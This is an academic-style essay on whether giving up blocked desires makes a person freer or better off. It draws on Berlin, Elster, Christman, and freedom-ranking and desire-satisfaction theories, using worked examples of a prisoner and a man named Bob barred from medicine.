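The difficulty is easiest to see with some simple rules. Suppose that each of them asks the library for the book if and only if they want it. If one person asks, the librarian hands it over. If both ask, she is tired of the quarrelling and keeps it behind the desk. Each person is free to borrow the book if they would get it by asking, given what the other is disposed to do. That gives four games:

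| Who wants the book | Is Fred free to borrow it? | Is Ami free to borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | No | No |
| Only Fred | Yes | No |
| Only Ami | No | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes |

The library has one copy throughout and the librarian never changes her rule, but the number of people who are free to borrow the book goes from none to one to two as first one person and then the other stops wanting to read it. If we add up their freedoms, the total is greatest when neither wants to read it. So the Stoic Retreat Problem, which the definition was supposed to avoid, comes back for groups. When there isn't enough of something for everyone, people can maximize their collective freedom to have it by all ceasing to want it.

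Fred does not become freer by giving up his own desire, however. If both want the book and he stops wanting it, Ami becomes free to borrow it and he stays as unfree as he was. He gains freedom only when she loses interest. Epictetus promised that people could free themselves, but in this game giving up a desire frees only the other person. The exception is if Ami wants the book only because Fred does. If he stopped wanting it, she would stop too, and he would then be free to borrow it, though he would no longer want to read it.

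Carter and Kramer replied that freedom depends on preferences here only causally, not conceptually. Ami's desire limits Fred's freedom because it leads her to ask for the book. He would be free to borrow it if she wanted it badly but was too shy to go to the desk, and he would not be free to borrow it if she had no wish to read it but always asked for new books out of habit. His freedom depends on what she is disposed to do, and her desire is only one possible cause of that. On the definition Berlin rejected, by contrast, a desire affects freedom even if it doesn't change what anyone does.

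This seems right to me about the library, and it makes the result less strange. A driver can do more on an empty road at four in the morning than at rush hour, partly because other people would rather be asleep, and nobody thinks this makes freedom a state of mind.

In their rejoinder, *Counterfactual success again*, Dowding and van Hees (2008) explained that they wanted a conception of freedom that would eventually let people measure it, both for groups within a society and across societies. For that purpose, knowing that the dependence is causal may not be very reassuring. Two towns might have identical libraries, but one is full of keen readers and the other is full of people who never open a book. Someone who counted what each resident is free to borrow would find the second town freer. Carter and Kramer could accept this, since any one resident there who took a sudden interest in a book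 would find it on the shelf. But the residents of either town couldn't all borrow the same book at once, so adding up what each person could do alone exaggerates what they could do together. Kramer emphasizes combinations of options, which gives him a reason to avoid such simple addition.

Dowding and van Hees preferred to change what counts as a constraint, and suggested counting only intentional ones. Ami borrows the book to read it, not to keep it from Fred, so on this view her interest in it doesn't make him unfree. It doesn't on Hindriks's test of moral responsibility either, because she does nothing wrong by borrowing a library book. His test looks like the better remedy, because the closing of the prison workshop still counts as a constraint, given the warden's duty to think about the prisoners.

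### Who changed the desire?

Berlin wrote that if freedom were a matter of satisfied desires, he could make people free, himself included, by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), Elster objects to the words "himself included". He agrees that a person isn't free just because she can do what she wants if others have conditioned her wants, or if they have adapted without her noticing, like the fox's. But he says there is more justification for calling her free if she has consciously shaped her own character so as to want only what she can get.

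Elster defines a free man as one who is free to do all the things that he autonomously wants to do, but admits that he can't define "autonomously". He can list many ways in which people come by desires that aren't their own, but he isn't confident that every other desire is autonomous. He therefore offers a partial test for everyday use. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free *not* to do it, then her desire doesn't come merely from having no alternative. Elster concludes that, other things being equal, her freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that meet these conditions.

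By this measure, the prisoner gains nothing by renouncing her three blocked wants. The same two open doors count before and after, because she wants to go through them and is free not to. Elster says that if two people can satisfy the same wants, the one with more blocked wants is freer, or more likely to be free, because that person's frustration is evidence of not having adapted. So deliberate renunciation can make the prisoner completely free by Elster's definition, but by his measure she is only as free as before, or slightly less. The measure is cautious because an observer usually can't tell whether someone gave up a want deliberately or merely adapted to its being blocked.

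Elster also tentatively suggests a way to tell them apart. Someone who loses options may stop caring about differences that used to matter to her, but she shouldn't *reverse* a preference. His example is a civilian who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. Elster takes this as a sign that the camp has shaped the man's preferences. If the man had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, it would show "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

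By this standard, a prisoner who once preferred the yard and now prefers the library has probably adapted, whereas a Stoic would have become indifferent between them. The test is unfair to a prisoner who starts going to the library because the yard is locked and discovers that she loves reading. Elster treats such learning separately and says it isn't reversible, so to distinguish it from adaptation, one would have to unlock the yard and see whether she still preferred the library.

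Christman agrees with Elster that the way a desire arises matters. He describes a woman brought up to believe that wives should be humble and subservient, who later moves to a place with plenty of opportunities for women. Her abusive husband tells her she may leave whenever she likes, but she wants to stay. Christman calls her unfree because her upbringing never let her reflect on her values in light of reasonable alternatives. She could leave, so on his view people can be unfree even when the only barrier is a desire they were taught to have.

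Christman applies the same idea to Berlin's objection. He thinks a slave who has stopped wanting to be free only because her chains wore her down is no freer than before. But if she could have resisted losing the desire, he thinks the chains no longer restrain her. Richard Arneson, another American philosopher, disagreed. By Christman's account, Arneson argued in "Freedom and Desire" (1985) that a contented slave is no freer than a miserable one, even if she became contented by reflecting on her character and changing it. Christman suspects that Arneson can't believe anyone could be truly indifferent to locks and chains.

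To make such indifference believable, Christman imagines a Tibetan monk who has sat meditating in one room for years while acolytes bring him food, and who will never want to leave. If somebody chains the door, Christman says, the monk's freedom of action is unaffected. But the monk lost his interest in leaving before the door was chained, so the example shows at most that the chain doesn't reduce his freedom. It can't show that losing the desire made him freer, because nothing was blocking the desire when he lost it. A real test would be a slave who gives up her desire while already in chains, and in that case Christman has to rely on the claim that Arneson denies.

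Christman may be wrong even about the monk. He says that the books on his shelf don't restrain him on a normal day, but would if a fire started and they blocked his only way out. A fire could start in the monk's room too. Christman can reply that this monk would sit still and burn, but most people would then doubt that the chain made no difference before the fire, since it would have stopped him if he had tried to leave. Berlin's account handles this case more easily. He thought that the importance of an option depends partly on the person's plan of life, so he can say that the chain makes the monk only slightly less free.

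Christman refuses to count every barrier to everything a person might want because, he says, there is no end to such barriers, so nobody could work out how free anyone is. That is a serious problem for measuring freedom, but the chained door is still a barrier.

None of these cases explains what is wrong when somebody else removes the desire. Berlin had trouble with this, since a persuader can leave all of a person's options as they were. Several defenders of negative freedom say that brainwashing does close options, and Kramer writes that people who control a person's mind "preclude" her from taking other paths. Garnett answers with a second chip example, this time with the chip in B's brain. Suppose B is 99% likely to choose one thing, and A uses the chip to make her 99% likely to choose another. She could still choose the first thing, just as she could have chosen the second before, so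 A hasn't prevented anything by the standard these philosophers apply to ordinary preferences.

Garnett argues that B loses freedom because she is subject to A's will. If A had changed her mind by giving her good reasons, she would have been just as likely to choose differently, but he wouldn't have been controlling her. Berlin could accept this explanation of the tyrant's wrong without relying on an ideal of rational self-mastery. It also limits the exception about threats. If A used the brain chip to remove B's wish to disobey him, he would never need to threaten her again, but she would be no less subject to him.

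Much real contentment is neither produced by a tyrant nor cultivated by a sage. Elster, following the French historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content with little. Rulers' behavior may have that effect, but only if they don't intend it. He thinks that subjects mostly adapt because constant frustration would be intolerable. If so, there may be no manipulator whose will has replaced theirs, in which case Garnett's idea of subjection doesn't explain why losing their desires fails to free them. Elster's explanation is that their new wants aren't autonomous. Berlin can explain it simply by pointing out that their options are the same as before.

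## Can freedom be measured without counting contentment as freedom?

To use Elster's measure of freedom, we need to know which of a person's wants are autonomous, but he admitted he couldn't define the word. Other writers have tried to compare people's freedom by looking only at their options, or at their options and preferences, without asking how each preference arose.

Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, explains why anyone would want to measure freedom. People often talk as if freedom came in amounts, saying that a free person has more of it than a slave, or that one country is freer than another. Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman defended capitalism as the system that maximizes individual freedom, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that socialism does. This is a real disagreement only if we can compare amounts of freedom.

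Some philosophers think freedom can't be measured. Felix Oppenheim held that people are free or unfree to do particular things, and that there is no overall freedom beyond this. Ronald Dworkin objected that freedom isn't a commodity. Economists mostly avoid the dispute by using freedom rankings, which are rules that order sets of options by how much freedom they offer, instead of looking for a quantity in the world to measure. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sorts these rankings by whether they use no preferences, a single preference ordering or several.

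### Counting the options

The simplest way to rank sets of options by freedom is to count the options and ignore preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived this ranking from three axioms that individually look harmless. First, any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither gives the person a choice. Second, having two options offers more freedom than having just one of them. Third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank relative to each other.

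We can compare a choice between being a doctor and being a farmer with a choice between being a baker and being a tailor. By the axiom about single options, {doctor} ties with {baker}. If we add farmer to both, {doctor, farmer} ties with {baker, farmer}. But {farmer} also ties with {tailor}, and if we add baker to both of those, {baker, farmer} ties with {baker, tailor}. So the two original choices tie. Similar steps work for larger sets, and the set with more options always ranks higher, so only the number of jobs matters. Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive", and Cote reports that they later rejected some of the conditions behind it.

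The philosopher Hillel Steiner also counts the options that other people have closed. His formula for a person's degree of freedom is F / (F + U), where F is the number of actions nobody prevents her from performing and U is the number somebody prevents. The prisoner with four open doors out of ten scores 0.4, regardless of what she wants.

Actions are harder to count than doors because we can describe what someone does in endless ways. A driver who signals a turn by hand also moves his arm and puts it out of the window. As Cote explains, Ian Carter treats all these as descriptions of a single bodily movement, and gives a movement more weight the more space and time its foreseeable consequences take up. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and another can't, clapping adds more to the first person's freedom. Carter doesn't expect anybody to take these measurements, but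 suggests estimating them from things like the market value of what a person owns and can do.

These measures all leave out what a person wants, so nobody can raise her score by becoming contented. But they also leave out whether an option is worth having. In his 1979 essay on negative liberty, Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a London driver many times a day, while a ban on worship might stop an Albanian once a week. If we count the actions that are prevented, Albania could well come out as freer, which Taylor thought absurd.

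Near-duplicates cause trouble too, since a second, almost identical farm job counts for as much as a place at medical school. Carter answers that similar actions overlap in space and time, and that he counts the overlap only once. A more direct remedy would be to let a new option add more freedom the less it resembles the most similar option already in the set. But Martin van Hees proved that if there are at least four options, no ranking can follow this rule and also be transitive. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, A offers at least as much as C.)

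Carter also defends leaving values out by arguing that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning that we have reasons to want it besides our reasons to want particular options. Cote sets out four of his arguments. A released prisoner is overjoyed before she has thought of anything in particular to do. People can't foresee what they will want later, so options they don't want now are still useful to have. A liberal state that refuses to judge between ways of life can't consistently declare some options worthless. And nobody can lead a life of her own making unless she has alternatives to turn down.

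These are good reasons for a contented person to care about options she doesn't currently want, but much weaker reasons for treating all options alike. Cote compares freedom to money, which people can want without knowing what they will spend it on. But how much money someone has depends on what the coins are worth, not just how many there are. Carter does weight actions, but by how much space they take up. An avalanche takes up more space than a vote, yet few people would think that being able to start an avalanche adds more to their freedom than being able to vote.

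Carter and Kramer agree that whether a person is free to do something does not depend on whether it is worth doing, but they disagree about how to add these freedoms up. Kramer lets the value of an option affect how much it contributes to a person's overall freedom, and Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, also argues that the overall measure needs both quantities and evaluations. On such a measure, losing public worship can reduce a person's freedom more than any number of traffic lights. But somebody has to decide how much each option is worth, and if the person herself decides, her answer may change once an option is closed to her.

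### Bob and the medical schools

Amartya Sen argued that a person's own preferences should affect how much freedom a set of options offers. He found it odd to count someone choosing among three awful options as being as free as someone choosing among three superb ones. Many economists have since proposed rankings that use preferences. Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* (2010) gives a rule general enough to cover several of them.

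They call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. To compare two sets, A and B, we pool their options to form A ∪ B, and write E(A ∪ B) for the options that are essential in the pool. The symbol # stands for "the number of". Then A offers at least as much freedom as B, written A ≽ B, on this condition:

A ≽ B if and only if #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ A] ≥ #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ B]

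The set that contains more of the pool's essential options offers more freedom, and sets that contain equally many tie. The rule doesn't specify which options are essential. If all of them are, it is the same as counting options. If only the person's favourite is, it ranks each set by its best member.

Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows what can go wrong with the rule. Bob can become either a doctor or a farmer, and he would rather be a doctor. A new government then bans all universities that teach medicine, so he can no longer become a doctor, and he comes to prefer farming. Was he freer before the ban?

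Suppose that only Bob's favourite option is essential. Before the ban his set was {doctor, farmer}, and now it is {farmer}. Pooling the two sets gives {doctor, farmer}. Before he adapts, his favourite in the pool is doctor, which only the earlier set contains, so that set wins 1 to 0. After he adapts, his favourite is farmer, which both sets contain, so they tie 1 to 1. The ranking then implies that the ban has taken away none of his freedom, and that he would gain none if the government reopened the medical schools. Counting the options in each set gives 2 to 1 both before and after he adapts.

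The rule was a strange measure of freedom even before Bob changed his mind. It ranks {doctor} above {farmer}, although he has no choice in either case, and it ranks {doctor} equal to {doctor, farmer}, although only the larger set lets him choose. Because the rule counts only his favourite option, it measures how good a job he can get rather than how free he is to choose one.

The tie arises only if Bob has really changed his preference. For Costella, preferring farming means being disposed to choose it when both jobs are available. If Bob praises farm life but would enrol as soon as the medical schools reopened, he still prefers to be a doctor, and the score stays at 1 to 0. Costella understands Elster's fox in the same way. A survey that asked Bob which job he preferred might not show whether his preference had changed.

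### What could a reasonable person want?

One way to keep Bob's adaptation out of the ranking is to use other people's preferences as well as his. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested something like this in 1982, and several economists have developed the idea, including Pattanaik and Xu in 1998. On their approach, an option is essential if a reasonable person could like it best. Some reasonable people would rather be doctors and others would rather be farmers, so both jobs are essential, and the earlier set ranks higher, by 2 to 1, whatever Bob comes to prefer. The approach also excludes worthless options. No reasonable person would choose to be beaten to death, so a government can't make people freer by offering it.

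The difficulty is deciding which preferences are reasonable. Foster showed in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) that, depending on the preferences chosen, a ranking of this kind can consider only the best option or only the number of options. Costella lists several standards that economists have tried, such as the preferences the person might have in future or those held by some share of her society, but none has won general agreement. A society's preferences can also adapt to what is blocked. Forty years after the ban, perhaps nobody in Bob's country would choose to be a doctor, and by that standard the ban would no longer count as a loss for anyone.

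Using several preference orderings at once can also make the ranking inconsistent. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example, which we can fill in with jobs. Suppose there are five kinds of reasonable person. Three would most like to be doctors, with dairy, pig and sheep farming as their respective second choices. The fourth would most like to be a baker and the fifth a tailor, and both would choose medicine next. The three farm jobs then offer more freedom than the two trades, by 3 to 2, and the two trades offer more than medicine alone, by 2 to 1. But nobody would choose a farm job if medicine were available, so medicine alone offers more than the three farm jobs, by 1 to 0, which makes the ranking circular. Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such failures of transitivity only if some single ordering could pick out the essential options in every set, though this ordering needn't be the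 person's own.

Constanze Binder proposed using the several points of view within one person. As Costella describes it, Binder ranks the options separately by each of the person's identities or deeper values. One option ranks at least as high as another overall only if it does so in every one of these rankings. Where the rankings conflict, the options stay unranked, and any consistent way of completing the overall ranking counts as a reasonable preference for that person.

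Suppose that Bob cares about healing people, which favours medicine, and about keeping his family's land, which favours farming. He could reasonably prefer either job, so the earlier set scores 2 and the later set scores 1. If all his identities favoured medicine, only medicine would be essential, and the scores would be 1 and 0. His current leaning towards farming doesn't change either result, provided his identities still rank the two jobs as they did before.

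This seems the best way to make "reasonable" depend on the individual without basing it solely on his current mood. Costella objects that it requires too much knowledge. Bob may not know all his deeper values or how each would rank the jobs, and an official trying to measure his freedom would find these things even harder to learn.

### Options a person can turn down

Costella thinks Bob's own overall preferences are enough to measure his freedom if we use them differently. She starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people value choices partly because choosing expresses who they are. A man who becomes a doctor when he could have farmed shows much more about what he cares for than he would if medicine were the only job open to him. So an option can matter to him even though he turns it down.

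Costella argues that a rejected option adds to the self-expressive value of a set only if it meets three conditions in relation to the person's favourite. She must be able to compare the two, as she can compare being a farmer with being a doctor but not with being the number nine. She must not be indifferent between them, since someone who would happily toss a coin for an espresso or an Americano expresses nothing by choosing one. And the option must not be worse in every respect she cares about. Bob, for example, expresses nothing more by refusing to be beaten to death than he already does by choosing a fulfilling life.

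She then counts the favourite and every option that meets these conditions as essential. Before Bob adapts, he prefers medicine but sees some merit in farming, so the earlier set has two essential options and the later set has one. After he adapts, he prefers farming. But on the accounts of adaptation that Costella surveys, he hasn't changed his mind about how the jobs compare in each respect. He gives more weight to the respects in which farming is better, or ignores what he knows. Medicine still looks better to him in some respect, so it still counts as essential, and the count remains 2 to 1.

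This answer is ingenious because it uses the preferences that caused the problem and requires little other information. But it works for only one kind of adaptation. The table compares {doctor, farmer} with {farmer} for four attitudes Bob might have.

| Bob's attitude | Counting | Favourites only | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers medicine, sees something in farming | 2 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 2 to 1 |
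| Prefers farming, sees something in medicine | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Is indifferent between them | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Tie |
| Thinks farming better in every respect | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Elster expected a true Stoic to be indifferent. If Bob had trained himself not to mind which job he did, he would express nothing by choosing between them, so by Costella's conditions the ban takes no self-expressive value from him. Her definition of adaptation excludes this case, because it requires him to end up strictly preferring farming. She can also say that medicine might still add to his freedom in another way, since she claims only that it adds no self-expressive value. But then we can't use her measure to work out how much freedom the Stoic has lost.

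The case in the last row is more troubling. Costella calls it higher-order adaptation, and her example is a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt worse in every way than a long, modest dress. Society has shaped the concerns by which she judges clothes. Costella treats this as a different phenomenon that still poses a problem for rankings based on preferences. But it closely resembles what Berlin feared from his tyrant. If the government persuades Bob that medicine is a useless profession with nothing to be said for it, the score becomes 1 to 1. So the measure registers the ban as a loss if the government has merely discouraged him, but not if it has conditioned him thoroughly. Binder's approach has the same weakness if the conditioning extends to Bob's identities.

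### Berlin's own list

Berlin never proposed a formula for measuring freedom, but he listed in a footnote what he would put in one. The list includes the number of possibilities open to a person, though he denied that these can be counted like apples. It also includes how difficult each possibility is to realize, what value the person and her society put on it, and how important it is in her plan of life, given her "character and circumstances". He thought we have to combine these somehow, and that the result will never be precise or beyond dispute. There may even be kinds of freedom that don't fit on a single scale. But he thought we could still give good reasons for saying that the average Swede of his time was a good deal freer than the average Spaniard or Albanian.

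The list avoids the worst results of pure counting. Being able to worship matters more in most believers' lives than being able to drive through a junction without stopping. The list also allows for options that are only partly open. If Bob could train abroad at great expense, the ban would make it harder for him to enter medicine without ruling it out. Cote develops measures that treat options as more or less accessible.

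But a plan of life can adapt. Suppose we divide ten points between Bob's two options according to their importance to him, and measure his freedom by adding up the points for the options that are open. At first medicine gets 8 and farming gets 2, so he has 10 points of freedom before the ban and 2 after it. Over the next few years he makes a life on the farm, and the points shift to 2 for medicine and 8 for farming. His freedom has apparently risen from 2 to 8, although no medical school has reopened. This is the retreat to the inner citadel, and Berlin's own footnote seems to imply that it increases freedom. His phrase about a person's circumstances adds to the problem, since the ban is now one of Bob's circumstances.

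Berlin could reply that a plan of life is steadier than a preference and is only one item on the list. Both points are true, but they only reduce the effect. We could instead keep using the importance Bob gave each job before the ban. That works for a year or two, but it seems wrong to judge a farmer of sixty by what he wanted at twenty. It also gives no answer for his children, who grew up after the ban and never planned to be doctors.

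A better reply is that the score rises from 2 to 8 only because the 2 uses Bob's old plan and the 8 uses his new one. By the old plan, {doctor, farmer} scores 10 and {farmer} scores 2, and by the new plan they score 10 and 8. The ban reduces Bob's freedom by either plan. Adapting doesn't increase it by either plan, because Bob has the same single option before and after he adapts, so the score stays the same. Berlin can therefore let importance count and still deny that Bob freed himself by learning to love the farm, as long as he never compares scores from different plans.

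The measured loss still shrinks when Bob changes his plans, though. Bob lost 8 points from the ban under his old plan and 2 under his new one. If he and society both stopped seeing any value in medicine, he would lose none. A government that used such a measure to decide which options to restore would give medicine low priority once people had got used to doing without it. It could avoid this by asking only whether Bob is free to become a doctor, which doesn't depend on what he wants, but it couldn't use the answer to choose between reopening the medical schools and removing a traffic light.

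## Does giving up a blocked desire make a person better off?

Berlin ridiculed accounts of liberty that treat eliminating a desire as being as good as satisfying it. Taken literally, that idea is about what is good for a person, and it has serious defenders as a claim about welfare. What Berlin said about doors does not refute them, since he allowed that someone can be better off without being freer.

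The dispute is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias*, from the early fourth century BCE. Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, tells Socrates that a person should let his desires grow as large as possible and find the means to satisfy them. Socrates asks whether people are then wrong to say that those who want nothing are happy. Callicles answers that they are wrong, because otherwise stones and corpses would be extremely happy.

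A defender of wanting nothing can reply that life doesn't go well or badly for a stone, and that the advice was meant for the living. Socrates instead compares two men. One has sound jars full of wine, honey and milk, and needn't think about them again. The other has leaky jars and must refill them day and night or suffer. Callicles prefers the leaky jars because he thinks pleasure lies in the pouring and that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone.

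But the man with full jars has what he wants, so he is a poor example of wanting nothing. The prisoner has two full jars and three empty ones that she can't fill. If she throws out the empty ones, is she as well off as if somebody had filled them?

### Four ways of counting

According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their basic desires are satisfied. A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. It is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not they know it. In an example from *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* (Pallies 2022), a man plants tulips and wants them to survive the winter. If they survive, his life goes better, and the more he wants them to survive, the more he benefits. This doesn't settle whether his life goes worse if the tulips die or merely fails to go better.

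The answer matters a great deal for the prisoner. The table gives her score under four rules, assuming that her five wants are basic and equally strong, with two satisfied and three blocked.

| Rule | At the start | She gives up the three blocked wants | The three wants are met | She gives up all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count satisfactions | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Satisfactions minus frustrations | −1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
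| Count frustrations only | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share satisfied | 40% | 100% | 100% | undefined |

If only satisfactions count, she gains nothing by giving up the three wants. If frustrations also count against her, she gains 3 by giving them up, half of the 6 she would gain by satisfying them. Only the last two rules treat eliminating a desire as equal to satisfying it.

The more frustration counts, the closer dropping a blocked want comes to being as good as having it met, but the two are equal only if satisfaction is worth nothing. If a frustration counts *w* times as much as a satisfaction, a person gains *w* for each blocked want she drops and 1 + *w* for each one that is met. When *w* is 9, dropping a want is worth 90% as much as having it met.

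The rules also give different advice about hope. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the warden will unlock a door, and that the prisoner benefits only if she still wants to go through it when he does. Some desire theorists accept that second assumption. If she drops the want, it contributes 0. If she keeps it, its expected contribution is *p* when only satisfactions count, so she should keep it however small the chance. When frustrations count equally against her, the figure is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and she should keep the want if the odds are better than even. When only frustrations count, it is −(1 − *p*), so she should drop any want she isn't certain to satisfy. That was the policy of the ascetic in Berlin's lecture, who wouldn't let himself want anything he couldn't be sure of. (If wanting the door open makes her petition the warden, keeping the want also raises *p*.)

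The American psychologist William James proposed something like the share rule in 1890, though for self-esteem rather than welfare. He defined self-esteem as a person's successes divided by their pretensions, meaning the things they set out to be or do, and observed that reducing the pretensions can raise the result. As a theory of welfare, the rule has odd results. A woman whose only want is satisfied scores 100%, while a woman who has satisfied 99 of her 100 wants scores 99%, yet few people would choose the first life for that reason. Adding trivial wants can also raise a person's score. If somebody makes the prisoner want the sun to rise, the guards to wear grey and the soup to be hot, and all three happen anyway, she has five of eight wants satisfied instead of two of five, and her share rises from 40% to 62.5%.

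Trivial wants inflate the first two scores too. Her count of satisfactions goes from 2 to 5, as it would if the warden had unlocked the three doors. Only the rule that counts frustrations alone is unaffected, which is one of its main attractions.

### Is a satisfied desire better than no desire?

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends the view behind that rule and calls it "antifrustrationism". He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good. In one of his examples, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that we have done anything for her. If creating a want and satisfying it does no good, then it seems to matter only that a want doesn't go unmet.

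Fehige's example is persuasive about pointless wants, but less so about others. A man who has never cared for music might come to love it and spend thirty years going to concerts. He would say he had gained more than relief from a craving for concerts. Kate's wish may add nothing to her life because she has no other reason to care about the tree. If so, the example shows only that some satisfactions are worthless, which is a much weaker claim than Fehige's.

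Antifrustrationism also has the alarming consequence that a long and happy life with one unmet wish, which scores −1, is worse than never being born, which scores 0. An empty world is therefore at least as good as any other, and better than any world where someone has an unmet desire. Callicles raised a similar objection when he said that if people who need nothing were happy, corpses would be happy too. Fehige's followers can explain why killing a happy person is wrong, since death frustrates most of what people want, but they can't say that it was good for her to have lived.

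Antifrustrationism gives more protection against manipulation than it first seems to. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, goals and loved ones but leave her with higher lifetime satisfaction. If satisfactions add up, satisfying six new, easy desires is better than satisfying five old, cherished ones, and she should take the pill. The post argues that if she would rather honour her present attachments, taking it could be worse for her. An antifrustrationist can agree, because the pill frustrates her wish to keep those attachments and the new satisfactions can't make up for that. The same may be true of a blocked desire. A mother whose son has disappeared may strongly want to keep longing for his return, and anyone who cured her of the longing would frustrate that wish.

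### Wanting the yard and hating the lock

Both subtraction and antifrustrationism assume that an unmet desire is bad for a person. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that a theory of what makes us badly off doesn't follow trivially from a theory of what makes us well off. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for us if, as the desire theory holds, satisfying our desires is good for us. One answer is frustration. Another, which several recent writers favour, is getting something one is averse to. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, illustrates the second answer with cats. Having a cat is good for you if you love cats. If you hate them, having one is bad for you, which is different from saying that *not* having one is good for you.

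Suppose the prisoner would like to go to the yard, but the lock doesn't bother her. On the aversion view, her blocked want does her no harm. She lacks a benefit, and she would still lack it if she stopped wanting to go. Now suppose she also hates each of the three locks. Her score is then 2 − 3, or −1. If she stops hating them, it rises to 2, even if she still wants to go out. So on this view, she would be better off if she stopped hating the locks, but she would gain nothing by giving up her desire for the yard.

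This seems to fit much of the sensible advice about disappointment, which is more often about bitterness than desire. But it is hard to apply, because a person who has wanted something for years usually hates whatever stands in the way, and may not be able to lose the hatred while keeping the desire.

### A machine for wanting what happens

All four rules have trouble with a case in *The Desire Machine*. Neuroscientists alter a person's desires so that he wants everything that happens. He returns to his ordinary life, where nothing can disappoint him, and slides into lethargy because he has no reason to change anything. Robert Nozick's older "experience machine", which philosophers use against the view that only pleasure matters, gives people simulated experiences, but this man really does get what he wants. He has a huge number of satisfied desires and no frustrated ones, and the share satisfied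 is perfect, so changing the accounting rule doesn't give the desire theorist a reason to stop the operation.

Epictetus comes close to recommending this in the *Handbook*, where he tells readers to wish for things to happen as they do happen. But his Stoic keeps acting and avoids the machine's lethargy. He still takes his medicine and talks back to the tyrant.

The question is hard partly because the answer depends on whether we judge the change by the person's old desires or the new ones. If we use the old desires, almost every change looks like a mistake, because people are less likely to bring about things they no longer want. Adults who wanted to be astronauts as children, for example, should never have stopped wanting it. If we use the new desires, the best ones to have are those that are easiest to satisfy. It would be better to want to take up woodworking than to want to go to Mars,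 and better still to want whatever happens.

A similar problem arose in measuring Bob's freedom after the government closed the medical schools. It could be avoided by never comparing a score based on his old plan with one based on his new plan. That solution is harder to use here, because Bob's plans were used only to measure the value of his options, whereas on the desire theory a person's wants are part of what makes her life good or bad. If the prisoner has really stopped wanting the yard, the theory can no longer count being kept out of it as bad for her.

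One repair is to require that new desires grow coherently out of old ones. *The Desire Machine* raises several objections to this, and the most damaging for the inner citadel is that coherence is too easy to achieve. Someone with no desires has a perfectly coherent set, yet would be better off gaining some. The requirement also implies only that a person shouldn't enter the machine, but it would still be true that he would be better off inside.

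The paper's own solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how *fitting* it is, meaning how much its object is worth desiring for that person. Suppose the prisoner's five original wants each have a weight of 1, and she replaces the three blocked ones with wants for whatever the kitchen serves, each with a weight of 0.1. She then scores 2.3, whereas she would have scored 5 if the warden had opened the doors. This matches intuition, but the paper concedes that it departs from the idea that a person's own desires settle what is good for them.

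The formula doesn't refute Epictetus either. He could accept it, give wealth, office and the yard zero weight, and put all the weight on judging and choosing well. The argument about renunciation would then be about what is worth wanting, and it is hard to see how any formula could settle that.

### Do small wants hide deprivation?

Amartya Sen objects to measuring welfare by desire or contentment because people who have never had much, such as a landless labourer or a wife dominated by her husband, may learn to enjoy small comforts and not to want what seems out of reach. He discusses a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were generally a badly deprived group.

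The survey supports the claim that people's answers are poor evidence of how they are doing. A desire theorist can accept this, because a widow who says she is well may still strongly want not to be ill. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also make a stronger claim, that even someone who truly wants little and has it may be badly off. Only this stronger claim conflicts with the desire theory. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. Men doing lighter work earned more and could be promoted, and she seemed to accept this as the way things were.

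Harriet Baber denies that such women have adapted in the relevant sense. In "Adaptive Preference" (2007), she argues that people like Jayamma prefer what they have to the alternatives actually on offer, such as having no work, but would take something better if they could get it. A desire theorist can then count them as badly off, because their preferences over the wider range of lives go unsatisfied. Baber is probably right about a great many people. Resignation is easy to mistake for contentment, especially when complaining is useless or dangerous. But her reply depends on what each person actually wants, so it doesn't apply to anyone who has really stopped wanting something better.

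Chris Heathwood's defence of the theory also covers those people. He holds that satisfying a desire is good for a person even if the desire has a bad history, and that the theory can explain what is regrettable about the deprived life by comparing it with others the person might have led. In the terms of the table, a woman brought up to want two things and given both scores 2. If she had grown up with five wants and the means to satisfy them, she would have scored 5, so the comparison shows her loss even though she has all she wants. This reply works only if the amount of satisfaction matters. On the share rule both lives score 100%, and on Fehige's both score 0, so the two rules most favourable to the inner citadel can't measure her loss.

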